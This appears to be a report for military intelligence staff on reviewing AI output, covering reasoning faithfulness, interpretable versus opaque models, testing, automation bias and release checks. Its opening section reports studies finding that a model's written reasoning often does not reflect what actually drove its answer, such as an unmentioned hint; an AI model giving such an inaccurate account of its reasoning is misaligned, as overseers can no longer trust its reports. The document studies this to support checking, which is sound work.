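In one geometry problem, a step in which the model rechecked its work raised the chance from 52% to 94%, so its importance was 42 percentage points. A similarly worded step had no effect. Other models were tested on identifying the important steps from the text alone, and the best one without special training scored one-ninth of the achievable maximum. Training raised scores considerably when the final answer was wrong, but much less when it was right. These were small models working mostly on mathematics, so the numbers may not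 apply to a current model reading port notices.

Du and colleagues also gave one small model 100 moral dilemmas. At least one reasoning step clearly affected the answer in 58% of its responses without a hint, but in only 15% with one. An officer who includes a guess in the question may therefore receive sensible reasoning that had almost no effect on the conclusion.

The written reasoning is still worth reading. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) notes that models trained to reason are more faithful than others, though far from perfect. The reasoning may also matter more on difficult tasks. Du and colleagues found that responses to the hardest mathematics problems almost always contained an important step, while those to easier ones often had none. The analysts learn something useful if the reasoning mentions the colonel's opinion, but if it doesn't, they can't conclude that the opinion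 had no influence.

A better check is to test the reason the model gives. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models to be consistent, describes changing whatever the model cited as decisive and checking whether the answer changes as it should. Suppose the model cites the allied report as decisive. The analysts can run the question ten times with the report and ten times without it. If the model calls the pier threatened in nine of ten runs either way, the report probably wasn't decisive. They must remove the three repeats too, because the test means very little if the same claim stays in the material.

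### Is an opaque model more accurate?

Rudin argues that a model does not have to be opaque to be accurate on structured data, meaning records with consistent, meaningful columns such as price, date and supplier. Many people accept opacity because they believe otherwise. Blanchard and Taddeo adopt Rudin's argument and recommend that intelligence agencies use interpretable models when they process data.

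Rudin had worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. The performance of different algorithms on the same data varied by at most 1%. The researchers gained much more by reading their models, finding and correcting errors in the records, and trying again. Supply records should offer similar gains. For example, if the transport section had seen a model link forklift breakdowns to light loads, it might have found its mislabelled cargo sooner.

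Recent comparisons partly support the argument. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared models on 40 datasets, using a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The EBM averaged 0.919, while LightGBM and XGBoost, two popular opaque models built from many decision trees, each averaged 0.917. That small lead came from 16 artificial datasets, and the averages imply a virtual tie on the real ones. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), an EBM scored 0.843 on answers to a health survey and the best opaque model scored 0.844. The EBM processed 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while the opaque model took more than 19 minutes.

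The strongest evidence against Rudin comes from TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets that measures how far each method falls short, on average, of the best method on each dataset. When *TabArena* (2025) introduced the benchmark, the gap was 14.4% for the EBM and 8.3% for LightGBM. In the October 2026 results that *TabAbax* (2026) reproduces, the gaps were 20.6% and 17.1%. The gap in those results was only 3.3% for LimiX-2, a newer kind of opaque model that developers train in advance on many other tables. The EBM is still fairly close to the opaque models that Rudin had in mind, but the newest opaque models are well ahead of both the EBM and those older models.

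The choice of interpretable model matters too. On one dataset in *XNNTab* (2025), logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors, scored 0.358 out of 1. A decision tree, also interpretable, scored 0.932, and XGBoost scored 0.974. Someone who tried only logistic regression would have concluded that accuracy required an opaque model like XGBoost.

For supply records, Rudin's argument that interpretable models can be as accurate as opaque ones holds best where the data are consistent, as they are for the U.S. Army's maintenance and spare parts. Researchers have already used decision trees to classify suppliers and predict late deliveries, according to *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning for Interpretable Decision-Making in Supply Chain Management* (2025). Where units record fuel in different ways, an interpretable model may be less accurate at first but more useful, because staff can see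 which entries make no sense. The datasets in the TabArena benchmark come from fields such as business, finance and healthcare, according to *Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), so a supply command should compare the two kinds of model on its own records. Rudin suggests requiring organisations that introduce opaque models to report how accurate interpretable ones are, and an army could write this into its contracts.

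An interpretable model may be worth using even if it is slightly less accurate. Suppose an opaque model and an interpretable one each flag 543 shipments, and the opaque model catches 45 of 50 compromised shipments while the interpretable one catches 43. If the reasons attached to the interpretable model's flags cut the average check from 30 minutes to 20, staff could check about 814 of them in the 271 hours they would need for the opaque model's 543. They could lower the interpretable model's threshold and check 271 more shipments, which might well include at least two of the seven it had missed.

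### Why the argument fails for written reports

The dock worker's post is free text rather than data in columns. An interpretable model could give points for words such as "divers", "pier" and "night", but the notice of a routine inspection might contain all three. The meaning depends on how the words fit together, and models that handle this well have so far been too complicated for people to follow. Rudin's claim about accuracy applied mainly to structured data, so it gives little reason to expect an interpretable model to match a language model on the 600 items.

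Software could first turn the reports into a table and then apply an interpretable model to it. This makes the scoring readable but leaves the extraction step opaque. If a language model has turned "may be considering" into "attack", the interpretable model will score an attack that nobody reported, even though its rules are clear.

Some parts of the work can still be made readable. Young mentions a method in which a language model translates a problem into a short program, which ordinary software then runs. The program itself produces the answer, so an analyst can read it to see how the system got there. This would work for asking whether the brigades' fuel will last until the tanker arrives, since the analyst can check the dates and the subtraction. The method can't settle what the divers were doing, because nobody knows how to write that question as a program.

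### Relying on tests instead

The UK Ministry of Defence accepts that it may be impossible to explain how a machine-learning system reached an individual decision. It judges such systems by how well they perform, so it considers testing critically important. Drivers similarly trust a fuel gauge without knowing how it works, because somebody has checked gauges of that type against tanks holding a known amount of fuel.

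This is a good argument, but it requires a lot of testing. The UK Ministry of Defence requires staff to define the conditions in which a system will operate, set performance targets for those conditions, and show that the system meets them, with more confidence where failure would be more dangerous. Staff must also examine how the system handles foreseeable inputs outside its intended use, how an enemy might attack it, and what happens when it fails.

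If a system makes no errors in n independent tests, we can be about 95% confident that its true error rate is below 3 ÷ n. To show that a translation tool gets fewer than 1% of dates wrong, a headquarters would therefore have to check about 300 port notices and find no errors. At five minutes each, the checks would take 25 hours, which a headquarters could manage before a crisis. It would have to repeat them when the model changed, which could be often under the Pentagon's 30-day rule for adopting new models.

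No such test is possible for the judgement that the fuel pier is about to be attacked, because nobody has 300 similar piers with known outcomes. In this respect the system differs from a fuel gauge, whose reading can be checked against a measured tank. An enemy may also be trying to make the system give a false answer, which is seldom a concern with gauges.

Even a very good test record doesn't show which answers are wrong. A tool that gets 99% of dates right could still get the date of the pier inspection wrong, so the analyst who reads the language should check that notice. The commander can reasonably rely on a well-tested tool to translate the rest. But if the model's output is the analysts' only reason for calling the pier threatened, they should leave the claim out of their judgement until they can support it with the original reports.

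## Reviewing AI output without relying on it too much

The analysts could check the tanker summary against the original reports and correct it before the commander reads it, or they could approve it unchanged because it reads well and the deadline is close. Automation bias makes two kinds of mistake more likely. An error of commission means acting on wrong output, for example by telling the commander that four sources confirm the threat to the fuel pier. An error of omission means missing something because the machine didn't flag it, such as the inspection notice if it was ranked near the bottom.

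Errors of omission are probably harder to prevent. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies, including experiments by Matzen and colleagues in which people searched images with an AI system's help. Participants had more trouble noticing a target the system had missed than rejecting a false alarm, which at least marks a place to check.

### Why people stop checking

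Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, attributed both errors largely to limits on attention. In the experiments they reviewed, people monitored a machine less closely when they were doing other tasks at the same time, and simple practice didn't fix this. Both experts and beginners were affected. Teams were also prone to automation bias, so adding a second reviewer won't necessarily help. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent this bias.

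Checking also becomes less rewarding as a tool improves. An analyst who needs three minutes to check a claim will find about one error per hour if 5% of claims are wrong, but only about one every five hours if 1% are wrong. Most people would start skipping checks long before then. Romeo and Conti cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that higher accuracy can increase trust and make automation bias more likely.

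People may also trust a tool on one job because it did well on another. In Duan and colleagues' experiment with reconnaissance photographs, participants carried trust from one AI system to the next, which people seldom do with human colleagues. Language models may encourage this because, as Okumura points out, they give advice on very different subjects in a consistent voice. For example, a model that has correctly translated a hundred berth notices will sound just as competent when it assesses an armed group's motives.

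*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, an article on the ethics of the problem, distinguishes weak automation bias from strong. An analyst shows weak bias by approving the summary without opening the inspection notice, which is one click away, and strong bias by deferring to the summary even after reading the notice. A more prominent link to the notice could help only with weak bias, because an analyst with strong bias already knows what the notice says.

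An AI draft can also narrow what reviewers look for. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026), a theoretical paper on safety engineering, describes four ways this happens. Reviewers think in the draft's categories, spend most of their effort verifying its contents, and doubt any problem they find that the AI didn't mention. Managers who see drafts produced in minutes then allow less time for review. Siddique estimates, without measuring it, that verification takes up 60% to 70% of reviewers' effort. In the theory, the four effects multiply, so if each left a reviewer with 80% of their ability to find problems, all four together would leave about 41% (0.8⁴).

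### Experiments on a military task

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own forces or an enemy's. They had 7 or 10 seconds for each of ten pictures, in which some of these features were hidden. After most answers, they received advice from a supposed AI algorithm or human analyst and could change their minds. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

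Participants' background in AI affected how often they changed their answers after AI advice. The predicted rate was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI. But these rates measure reliance, not error, because they include both people who corrected a wrong answer and people who abandoned a right one.

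Skill at the task mattered too. People who had failed every practice picture changed their answers more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those with perfect practice scores.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison used only the easier pictures, which showed enough for participants to work out the answer. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI, they found that about 18% of the public group and 8% of the cadets followed the AI's advice when it was wrong.

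This result is encouraging for armies, and it counts against Horowitz and Kahn's earlier assumption that the public is a fair substitute for the people who would do this job. West Point's teaching about AI and military decisions may explain the result, but cadets, unlike other students, have also chosen a military career, and they took the test three years after the public did. Fewer than half of the cadets the researchers contacted completed it. The result also depends on a small number of mistakes, since cadets followed wrong AI advice only 20 times on the easier pictures.

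The finding doesn't necessarily contradict Parasuraman and Manzey, because training could reduce automation bias without preventing it. But the participants were cadets, not working intelligence analysts, and recognising a tail shape in ten seconds is very different from reviewing a summary of 600 reports. The experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

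Every participant answered once before seeing the AI's advice, which is a common countermeasure against automation bias. People who see the AI's answer first may therefore follow wrong advice more often than these participants did.

### Evidence from other professions

The 35 studies Romeo and Conti reviewed had 19,774 participants, but nearly half of those came from Horowitz and Kahn's experiment. Healthcare was the most common subject, with 11 studies.

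Some of the effects in medicine are very large. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign risk categories to mammograms after seeing an AI system's suggestion. The most experienced group chose the right category 82% of the time when the AI was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced group, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%, so experience reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

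People's opinions of a tool may not show how much they rely on it. In a study by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists rated diagnostic advice as lower in quality when it supposedly came from AI, but they relied on it anyway. A supervisor who asks analysts whether they trust the summarising tool could therefore be misled even if they answer honestly.

Some studies found no automation bias. Selten and colleagues tested 124 police officers and found that they mostly accepted recommendations that agreed with their own judgement. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found that participants were more likely to follow a low score and end a teacher's contract if the teacher's name sounded Moroccan than if it sounded Dutch. At the fuel port, an analyst who already expects an attack might therefore question the summary's reassuring sentences and approve the alarming ones.

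None of the 35 studies lists a language model as the assistant, so they are only indirect evidence about reviewing AI summaries. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) is more directly relevant. In its experiment, 69 readers with machine-learning expertise evaluated research abstracts written by a person, written by a model, or edited by a model. The readers couldn't reliably tell which was which, though they were confident in their guesses, and they rated the edited abstracts highest. The model was small and old, and the experiment didn't test whether readers caught errors. Still, the results are a good reason to mark the machine-written sentences in a draft, because reviewers probably won't recognise them by style.

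Siddique cites a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities. This suggests that the danger of relying too much on AI extends well beyond quick decisions about pictures.

A second language model used as the reviewer can also rely too much on what it is given. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, had models look for security flaws in computer code with the help of notes from another program. Notes that falsely said the code contained a necessary safety check reduced the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. Notes that falsely reported a missing check never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it.

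A summary can also contain false assurances, such as "no other report mentions activity at the pier". Readers can easily pass over this sentence because it doesn't call for any action, so an analyst should check it with a separate search. Liu and Gao found that giving the models instructions didn't reliably help. Verifying each note in a separate step raised accuracy by 12 points for one model, but the gain for another was smaller and not statistically significant.

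### Ignoring a system that works

Reviewers can also rely on AI too little. Parasuraman and Riley distinguish misuse of automation (relying on it too much) from disuse (neglecting it). Both have contributed to deaths. Horowitz and Kahn attribute two Patriot missile accidents that killed three people in 2003 partly to an automated aid's error and partly to crews' established practice of defaulting to automatic settings. By contrast, Kahn and colleagues report that the crew of the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

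If most of the leads an AI system gives an agency's investigators are worthless, the investigators are right to ignore them and spend their time elsewhere. To check the quality of the leads, the agency can follow up a random sample of the ignored ones and compare the results with those from the investigators' own leads.

False alarms are a common cause of disuse. The shipment model described earlier caught 45 of 50 compromised shipments, but only 8% of its flags were correct. If inspectors grew tired of opening clean crates and checked only one flag in five, chosen at random, they would find about nine of the 50. A model with 90% recall would then be no more useful than one with 18% recall if inspectors checked all of the second model's flags.

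First impressions can also cause lasting distrust. Nourani and colleagues found that people who encountered a system's weaknesses first made fewer errors from overreliance but underestimated what it could do. Labels may have a similar effect. In a study by Akpinar and colleagues, readers judged abstracts partly by whether they believed AI was involved, even when that belief was wrong. An "AI-generated" label might therefore lead an analyst to dismiss a good translation. The label would be more useful if it also gave the tool's tested error rate for translating port notices.

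Kahn and colleagues report that cadets and the public both rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time, but this figure greatly exaggerates disuse. With 236 cadets, five easier pictures each, and AI advice in four of nine conditions, there should have been about 524 rounds with AI advice. The percentage is based on 516 rounds, so it seems to cover nearly all of them. It must therefore include many rounds in which participants were right from the start and had no reason to change their answer.

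### When review makes the output worse

Suppose an AI system extracts 1,000 dates from port notices and gets 50 of them wrong. A hurried reviewer catches 30% of the errors but also changes 2% of the correct dates to wrong ones.

- AI errors that remain: 70% of 50 = 35
- Correct dates that the reviewer spoils: 2% of 950 = 19
- Final error rate: 54 ÷ 1,000 = 5.4%

The headquarters would have had slightly better dates without the review. If the reviewer had caught 70% of the errors, 15 would have remained, and the final error rate would have been 3.4%. The general formula is:

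final error rate = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w

Here e is the AI's error rate, c is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and w is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer spoils. With the same values for e and w, the reviewer has to catch more than 38% of the errors to improve the result (0.95 × 0.02 ÷ 0.05).

| Review of 1,000 dates | AI errors left | Correct dates spoiled | Final error rate |
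|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 50 | 0 | 5.0% |
| Skims everything and catches 30% of errors | 35 | 19 | 5.4% |
| Checks everything and catches 70% | 15 | 19 | 3.4% |
| Checks a random third and catches 90% of the errors there | 35 | 6 | 4.1% |
| Reviews a better AI, with 1% errors, and catches 70% | 3 | 20 | 2.3% |

A reviewer who is short of time gets better results by checking a third of the dates properly than by skimming them all. Both approaches catch 15 errors, but skimming gives the reviewer many more chances to change a correct date to a wrong one. Prioritizing the dates that could change a decision should improve the result further.

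Careless changes do more damage as the AI improves. If only 1% of dates are wrong to begin with, a reviewer who wrongly changes 2% of the correct ones will make the table worse even if they catch every error. The remedy is to have a second person confirm each change against the original notice. The skimming reviewer makes only 34 changes, so at three minutes each, the second check would take under two hours.

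The 2% figure may be optimistic for matters of judgement. The most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study chose a wrong category about 18% of the time even when the AI had suggested the right one. The formula also treats all mistakes as equally serious. When inspectors review shipment flags, missing a bomb is far worse than opening a clean crate, so a review that increases the total number of mistakes could still be worthwhile.

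### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

The best-supported countermeasure is to make reviewers think before they accept the AI's answer. Buçinca and colleagues tested this with 199 people choosing ingredient substitutions. Some participants had to answer first, some had to wait for the AI's suggestion, and others received it only on request. As a group, these methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but participants liked them less because they took more mental effort.

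Agudo and colleagues found a similar effect when people assessed a defendant's guilt. Those who received the AI's assessment before forming their own view were more likely to agree with it when it was wrong.

Having reviewers answer before they see the AI's answer also has drawbacks. In work by Cabitza and colleagues with radiologists and cardiologists, showing doctors the AI's answer first improved their diagnoses overall, although wrong advice also influenced them more. Doctors who decided first sometimes clung to their own view, or later trusted the AI too much because it had agreed with them. Answering first is therefore most useful when a wrong AI answer would cause serious harm and the reviewer knows enough to form a sensible opinion alone.

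The tanker decision meets both conditions. Nobody can read all 600 items before opening the summary, but one analyst could spend half an hour of the 24 hours available reading a dozen items about the pier and writing down an initial conclusion. The analyst would then compare this note with the summary and explain any difference.

Siddique recommends choosing a way of working based on which distortions it removes. People and the AI can analyse the same material separately, after which a lead analyst combines the results. This keeps the AI's draft from influencing anyone's first analysis, but people have to do the full job themselves. In a less demanding version, analysts finish their own assessment and then ask the AI what they have missed. This keeps the AI from determining where they look first, though they may still dismiss a good suggestion or doubt a finding of their own that the AI doesn't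 support.

### Explanations and confidence figures

Explanations of AI output can increase reviewers' reliance on wrong answers. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues gave 92 radiologists mammograms, some with coloured maps of the areas that influenced the AI's output. The maps improved accuracy when the AI was right but encouraged overdiagnosis when it was wrong, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the coloured areas and neglected the rest.

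Changing the length of an explanation isn't enough to prevent overreliance. Cecil and colleagues found that complex explanations overloaded people who were selecting job candidates. Jacobs and colleagues, who studied antidepressant prescriptions, found that very simple explanations were especially misleading when the AI was wrong. A study of 731 people solving mazes, by Vasconcelos and colleagues, was more promising. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made the AI's answer easy to check compared with solving the maze unaided.

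For the fuel-port summary, this favours a link that opens the inspection notice at the relevant sentence, which an analyst can compare with the claim in seconds. A three-paragraph, model-generated explanation of why the pier is unsafe would take longer to read and might make the claim more persuasive without helping the analyst check it. Building good links takes some software work, and someone has to confirm that they lead to the right passages.

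The evidence for displaying the AI's confidence is weaker. Several of the medical researchers proposed it, but Buçinca and colleagues found that displaying uncertainty, one of their simpler methods, did less to prevent overreliance than making people think first. Tatasciore and Loft gave 160 students feedback meant to adjust their trust in a system for managing uncrewed vehicles, but it didn't help.

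In an experiment by Kahn and colleagues, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested. This was reasonable, but the description had no connection with whether the advice was right. An untested confidence figure can mislead careful people in the same way. Before displaying "80% confident" beside extracted dates, a headquarters should check at least 100 dates with that label to see whether about 80% are correct. It should leave out the figure for the chance of an attack on the pier, because it has no comparable set of cases to test.

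### Workload and responsibility

Reviewers need enough time before and after they receive the AI's answer. Cao and colleagues gave 40 people different amounts of time at each stage. Participants who had more time to study the problem before seeing the AI's answer trusted their own judgement more, and those who had less time to make the final decision were more influenced by the AI. The effect was weaker on a spatial reasoning task, which required more logic.

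A supervisor can use the time each check takes to limit how many claims an analyst reviews. At three minutes per claim, one analyst can check 20 claims in an hour. If 60 arrive, the supervisor should add two analysts, allow three hours, or choose 40 to send forward labeled as unchecked. Without a limit, the analyst will probably skim all 60, and the commander will assume that somebody has checked them.

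Reminding reviewers that they are responsible takes much less effort, but it doesn't seem to work. Kupfer and colleagues asked 93 people to select job candidates with help from an AI dashboard. Those who learned that the system could make errors checked its recommendations more thoroughly, but emphasising participants' responsibility made no significant difference. A signature line is therefore a weak safeguard on its own. A short warning that "this tool often drops the word 'may'" gives the analyst something to look for.

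### Keeping analysts' skills in practice

Romeo and Conti identify professional experience as the most consistent protection against automation bias. In Kücking and colleagues' study of 210 nurses and doctors, those trained in wound care were less likely to agree with an AI system's false assessments of wounds. Dikmen and Burns found that even giving non-experts knowledge of the subject helped them rely less on wrong predictions about loans.

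AI could gradually weaken this protection. An analyst who has spent years reading harbour notices may find it odd that divers would need two nights for sabotage, but a new analyst who has only approved AI summaries may never develop that sense. Dratsch and colleagues raised this risk of "deskilling" for radiologists, even though AI may help beginners perform more like experts in the meantime.

Rotation is a precaution that reduces output only slightly. In the earlier example, one analyst could write 8 reports a day by hand or 11 with AI and full checks. Working by hand every tenth day would reduce ten days' output from 110 reports to 107. The manual day would also give the headquarters some practice for when the system fails.

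The evidence for rotation is indirect, because it shows that experience protects people but not how much practice maintains that experience. A supervisor can keep the reports from rotation days and compare their speed and accuracy over a year. If the reports get slower or less accurate, one day in ten isn't enough.

### Measuring how much reviewers rely on AI

The simplest measure, how often reviewers approve the output, is nearly useless. If an AI system is right 95% of the time, a perfect reviewer approves 95% of its outputs. A reviewer who rejects one output in 20 at random also approves 95%, but catches only about 5% of the errors. The supervisor needs separate figures for how often each reviewer accepts wrong output and rejects correct output.

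Supervisors can directly measure how often reviewers catch errors by planting known ones. Airports similarly project images of weapons into X-ray scans of real bags. A supervisor could change "may be considering" to "is planning" in one practice summary, remove an inspection notice from another, and record whether the reviewer notices. The test needs to include omissions, like the missing notice, because reviewers who are good at catching false statements may still overlook missing information.

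Small tests give only rough estimates. If a team finds 14 of 20 planted errors, its measured catch rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 46% and 88%. If it finds 70 of 100, the range narrows to roughly 60% to 79%. The supervisor can also estimate how often reviewers' changes replace something correct by checking a sample of those changes against the original reports.

Planted errors take time to prepare. One that reached the commander could do real harm, so old cases are safer to use than live reports. Nourani's results suggest that reviewers who see too many failures may begin to dismiss good output, so the supervisor should tell them afterwards which errors were planted.

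If analysts record an opinion before they read the AI's answer, the supervisor can also calculate the weight of advice, which several of the studies used:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose an analyst first puts the chance of a threat at 20%, the AI puts it at 60%, and the analyst settles on 50%. The analyst has moved 30 of the 40 percentage points towards the AI's estimate, a weight of 0.75. That may have been sensible if the AI had found a report the analyst had missed. But if the same analyst's weight is around 0.75 on practice cases whether the AI's evidence is strong or weak, the analyst is probably responding to the AI's number without assessing its evidence.

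Supervisors can use software logs to spot missing reviews with less effort than running an experiment. If a summary should take 36 minutes to check and an analyst approves it after 90 seconds without opening a source, the supervisor knows that nobody has reviewed it. Logs are weaker evidence that a review took place, since an analyst can leave a notice open for half an hour without reading it.

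## Checking a report before it is released

Once the analysts have corrected the tanker summary, somebody at the headquarters has to decide whether to release it to the commander. A mistake takes minutes to fix before release. Afterwards, other staffs may copy it into their own reports, and ships or aircraft may already be moving because of it.

### What the American standards demand

Analytic standards are written rules for how intelligence products handle sourcing, uncertainty, assumptions and alternatives. The best-known set is Intelligence Community Directive 203, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies. Congress required such rules in 2004, after the agencies had badly misjudged Iraq's weapons programs. The current text is ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), with later amendments. The newest amendment requires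 agency heads to train their analysts in the standards every year. *IC Analytic Standards*, a page on the agencies' public website, gives June 2023 as the date of the latest approval.

Under the directive, analysis has to be objective, independent of politics, timely and based on all available sources. It also has to follow nine rules of tradecraft, meaning analysts' working methods. Four of the nine matter most for AI drafts:

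- Sourcing: the report identifies its sources and describes how good they are, including their age, their access to the facts, and any sign of bias or deception.
- Uncertainty: the report gives the likelihood of each major judgement, the analyst's confidence in the basis for it, and the causes of doubt.
- Facts, assumptions and judgements: the report keeps these apart. It states any assumption that holds up the argument and explains what would follow if that assumption were wrong.
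- Alternatives: the report assesses other plausible explanations, especially when uncertainty is high or an unlikely event would have grave results.

ODNI also defines standard terms for seven bands of likelihood. For example, "unlikely" means 20% to 45%, and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. In the fuel-port example, the correct 25% chance of a threat is "unlikely", while the 90% that came from counting one informant four times is "very likely". A draft that made this mistake would use the correct term for 90% but still rate the threat three bands too high.

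Another rule forbids combining a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, as in "We have high confidence that an attack is likely." A reader may confuse the strength of the evidence with the probability of the attack.

The directive binds the intelligence community as federal law defines it. That definition includes the agencies and the armed services' intelligence branches, but it doesn't list combatant commands such as Special Operations Command. Some military analysts may therefore come under these rules only through the Pentagon's own instructions. The directive also lets analysts adapt the standards to a product's purpose, deadline and readers. That is sensible, since a two-line warning can't contain everything that a national estimate does, but it also gives a hurried officer an easy excuse to skip standards that should apply.

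### Meeting the standards on paper

*Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) lists what a generative AI tool would have to do to satisfy two of the nine rules, those on separating facts from judgements and on considering alternatives. McMahon, a U.S. government intelligence analyst on a fellowship at Harvard's Belfer Center, did not report testing these requirements on a real tool.

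In one of McMahon's examples, a surveillance team following a suspected spy records that the suspect drove through stop lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and pulled over. A tool that summarises this as "drove evasively" has replaced three facts with a judgement. McMahon would let the tool suggest that the driving may be a way of detecting surveillance, provided it lists the facts first and cites a source on what such behaviour looks like. The tool also has to change its conclusion if a later report shows that somebody else was driving.

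These are good requirements, and a current model can probably meet most of them if given clear instructions. McMahon supplies a prompt that instructs the tool to distinguish information in its library from its assumptions and judgements. But a model can produce the required headings and phrases whether or not anyone has done the work behind them.

| What the standards ask for | What an AI draft easily supplies | What may still be wrong |
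|---|---|---|
| A description of each source | "A source with good access" | Nothing in the model's input describes the source's access |
| A likelihood | "Likely", an approved term | No analyst has estimated the likelihood |
| Facts kept apart from judgements | Two separate headings | "Drove evasively" appears under facts |
| Alternatives | A paragraph with two other explanations | Nobody has looked for evidence of either |
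| Consistency with earlier reports | "This judgement is unchanged" | The model never received the earlier reports |

The alternatives paragraph is probably the easiest to fake unintentionally. A model asked for other explanations of the divers at the fuel pier might suggest recreational diving and a search for a lost anchor, then give sound reasons for rejecting both. The paragraph would look thorough but miss the explanation that matters, the port's own inspection, because a model that never received the notice has no evidence for it. McMahon requires a tool to explain why each alternative is weaker than the main judgement, but a model can do that fluently for alternatives that were never serious.

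McMahon also agrees with Welton Chang, who has written on measuring analysts' performance, that following tradecraft standards is different from being right. This distinction is older than AI, but filling in every required part of a report used to take an analyst hours, and some of that time went into thinking about the contents.

McMahon proposes adding a paragraph to the directive under which analysts who use generative AI "must rely on their own, independent judgment" and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. This rightly makes analysts responsible for their judgments. But it is hard to enforce because, as McMahon concedes, an analyst's own thinking may become difficult to separate from what the tool suggested. A note the analyst wrote before opening the AI's answer would be some evidence of independence.

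The proposed wording also has a weakness in its scope, because McMahon deliberately limited it to analysts' judgements and left out the large volume of data that machines process beforehand. An analyst who asks a machine to identify what is in a crate may regard that as data processing, but the identification can matter more than any judgement in the report.

### A release procedure

A headquarters can apply the standards by taking these six steps in order. Someone other than the author should be in charge of the steps and work from the original material, because a reader who sees only the finished draft is likely to miss the same things the author did.

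1. Trace each key claim to an original. A claim is key if removing it could change the decision. The checker opens the port notice, the cargo list or the intercepted message and compares its wording with the draft's. A chatbot's answer is never an original, and neither is another agency's summary. If nobody can find the original, the claim comes out or goes forward as an unconfirmed lead.
2. Confirm that the sources are independent. The checker asks how each source came to know what it reports. A secret source and a public one can still have the same origin, for instance when two officials on an intercepted call are discussing something they read in a newspaper.
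3. Seek a plausible alternative. Somebody who did not write the draft writes down the most likely innocent explanation and spends at least half an hour looking for evidence that it is true.
4. Ask a subject expert. A navy diver could tell the analysts whether pier inspections happen at night, perhaps because tankers use the berth by day. The expert should receive the original post and notice before the draft.
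5. Mark which parts AI produced, and who checked them.
6. Match the depth of checking to the action the report could trigger. The releasing officer asks what is the most drastic thing a reader could do because of this report. If the checks so far are too weak for that, the officer sends it back.

For the tanker summary, tracing four key claims at 15 minutes each would take an hour. Calling the ally might take another hour. Searching for an innocent explanation and talking to the diver might take half an hour each, and the marking might take 15 minutes. In total, this would take three and a quarter of the 24 hours available.

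Some reports can't wait that long, and ODNI requires analysis to arrive in time to be useful. Under the directive, analysts also should not avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong. An analyst with an alarming but unchecked finding can immediately send a short alert, state that it is unconfirmed, and ask other units for help. Commanders can then watch the pier or the ship without assuming that the analysts know what is happening there.

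### Marking what AI produced

Provenance is the record of where a claim came from and which people and tools handled it. McMahon thinks the directive already leaves room for recording the use of AI, because it calls for analysts to describe their "methodologies". But McMahon sees this as difficult because analysts may not know when a tool has already processed the material they rely on. For example, an analyst who receives an English translation can't always tell whether a person or a machine made it.

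Software should add an entry to the record whenever it translates, extracts or summarises something, so that nobody has to remember to do it. If the history is missing, the entry should read "unknown", because a blank would suggest that no machine was involved.

A single label on the cover, such as "AI helped prepare this report", would do little good. So many staff use GenAI.mil that the label would soon appear on almost everything, and readers would stop noticing it. The marks are more useful when they belong to particular claims. For the fuel port, they might look like this:

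- Divers at the pier on two nights: AI translated the post, and an analyst compared the translation with the original.
- Underwater inspection this month: AI translated the notice, and an analyst confirmed the dates.
- Possible attack on an unnamed port: the summary quotes an allied report, whose original source the headquarters has not seen.
- Weather and berths: AI wrote this paragraph, and nobody has checked it.

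A commander can read these marks in under a minute and learn which sentences to question. The marks should cover any step that could change the meaning, such as translating, identifying an object, choosing what to leave out or estimating a probability. They shouldn't cover spelling corrections or page layout, because the extra marks would bury the important ones.

Provenance marks also disappear when somebody pastes a sentence into another report. For the most dangerous claims, it is safer to state the provenance in the sentence itself. "A chatbot identified the cargo as weapons components, and no specialist has confirmed this" is awkward, but anyone who copies the claim will probably copy the warning with it.

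### How much checking is enough

Suppose a command releases 1,000 AI-assisted reports a year and has 500 hours to check them. If it divides the time equally, each report gets 30 minutes. If it instead spends 10 hours on each of the 20 reports that could lead to the use of force, that takes 200 hours and leaves about 18 minutes for each of the other 980. Taking about 12 minutes from each ordinary report seems justified, because it allows 20 times as much attention to each of the dangerous ones.

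The arithmetic holds only if the command can identify those 20 in advance. A port notice that a clerk will use to book a berth needs little beyond the first step. A report that could send armed people aboard a foreign ship needs every step, and a second check of the originals just before the operation begins.

Rare and alarming findings deserve more suspicion than routine ones, because most of them will be false alarms, as with the flagged shipments.

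### The Chinese ship report of 2026

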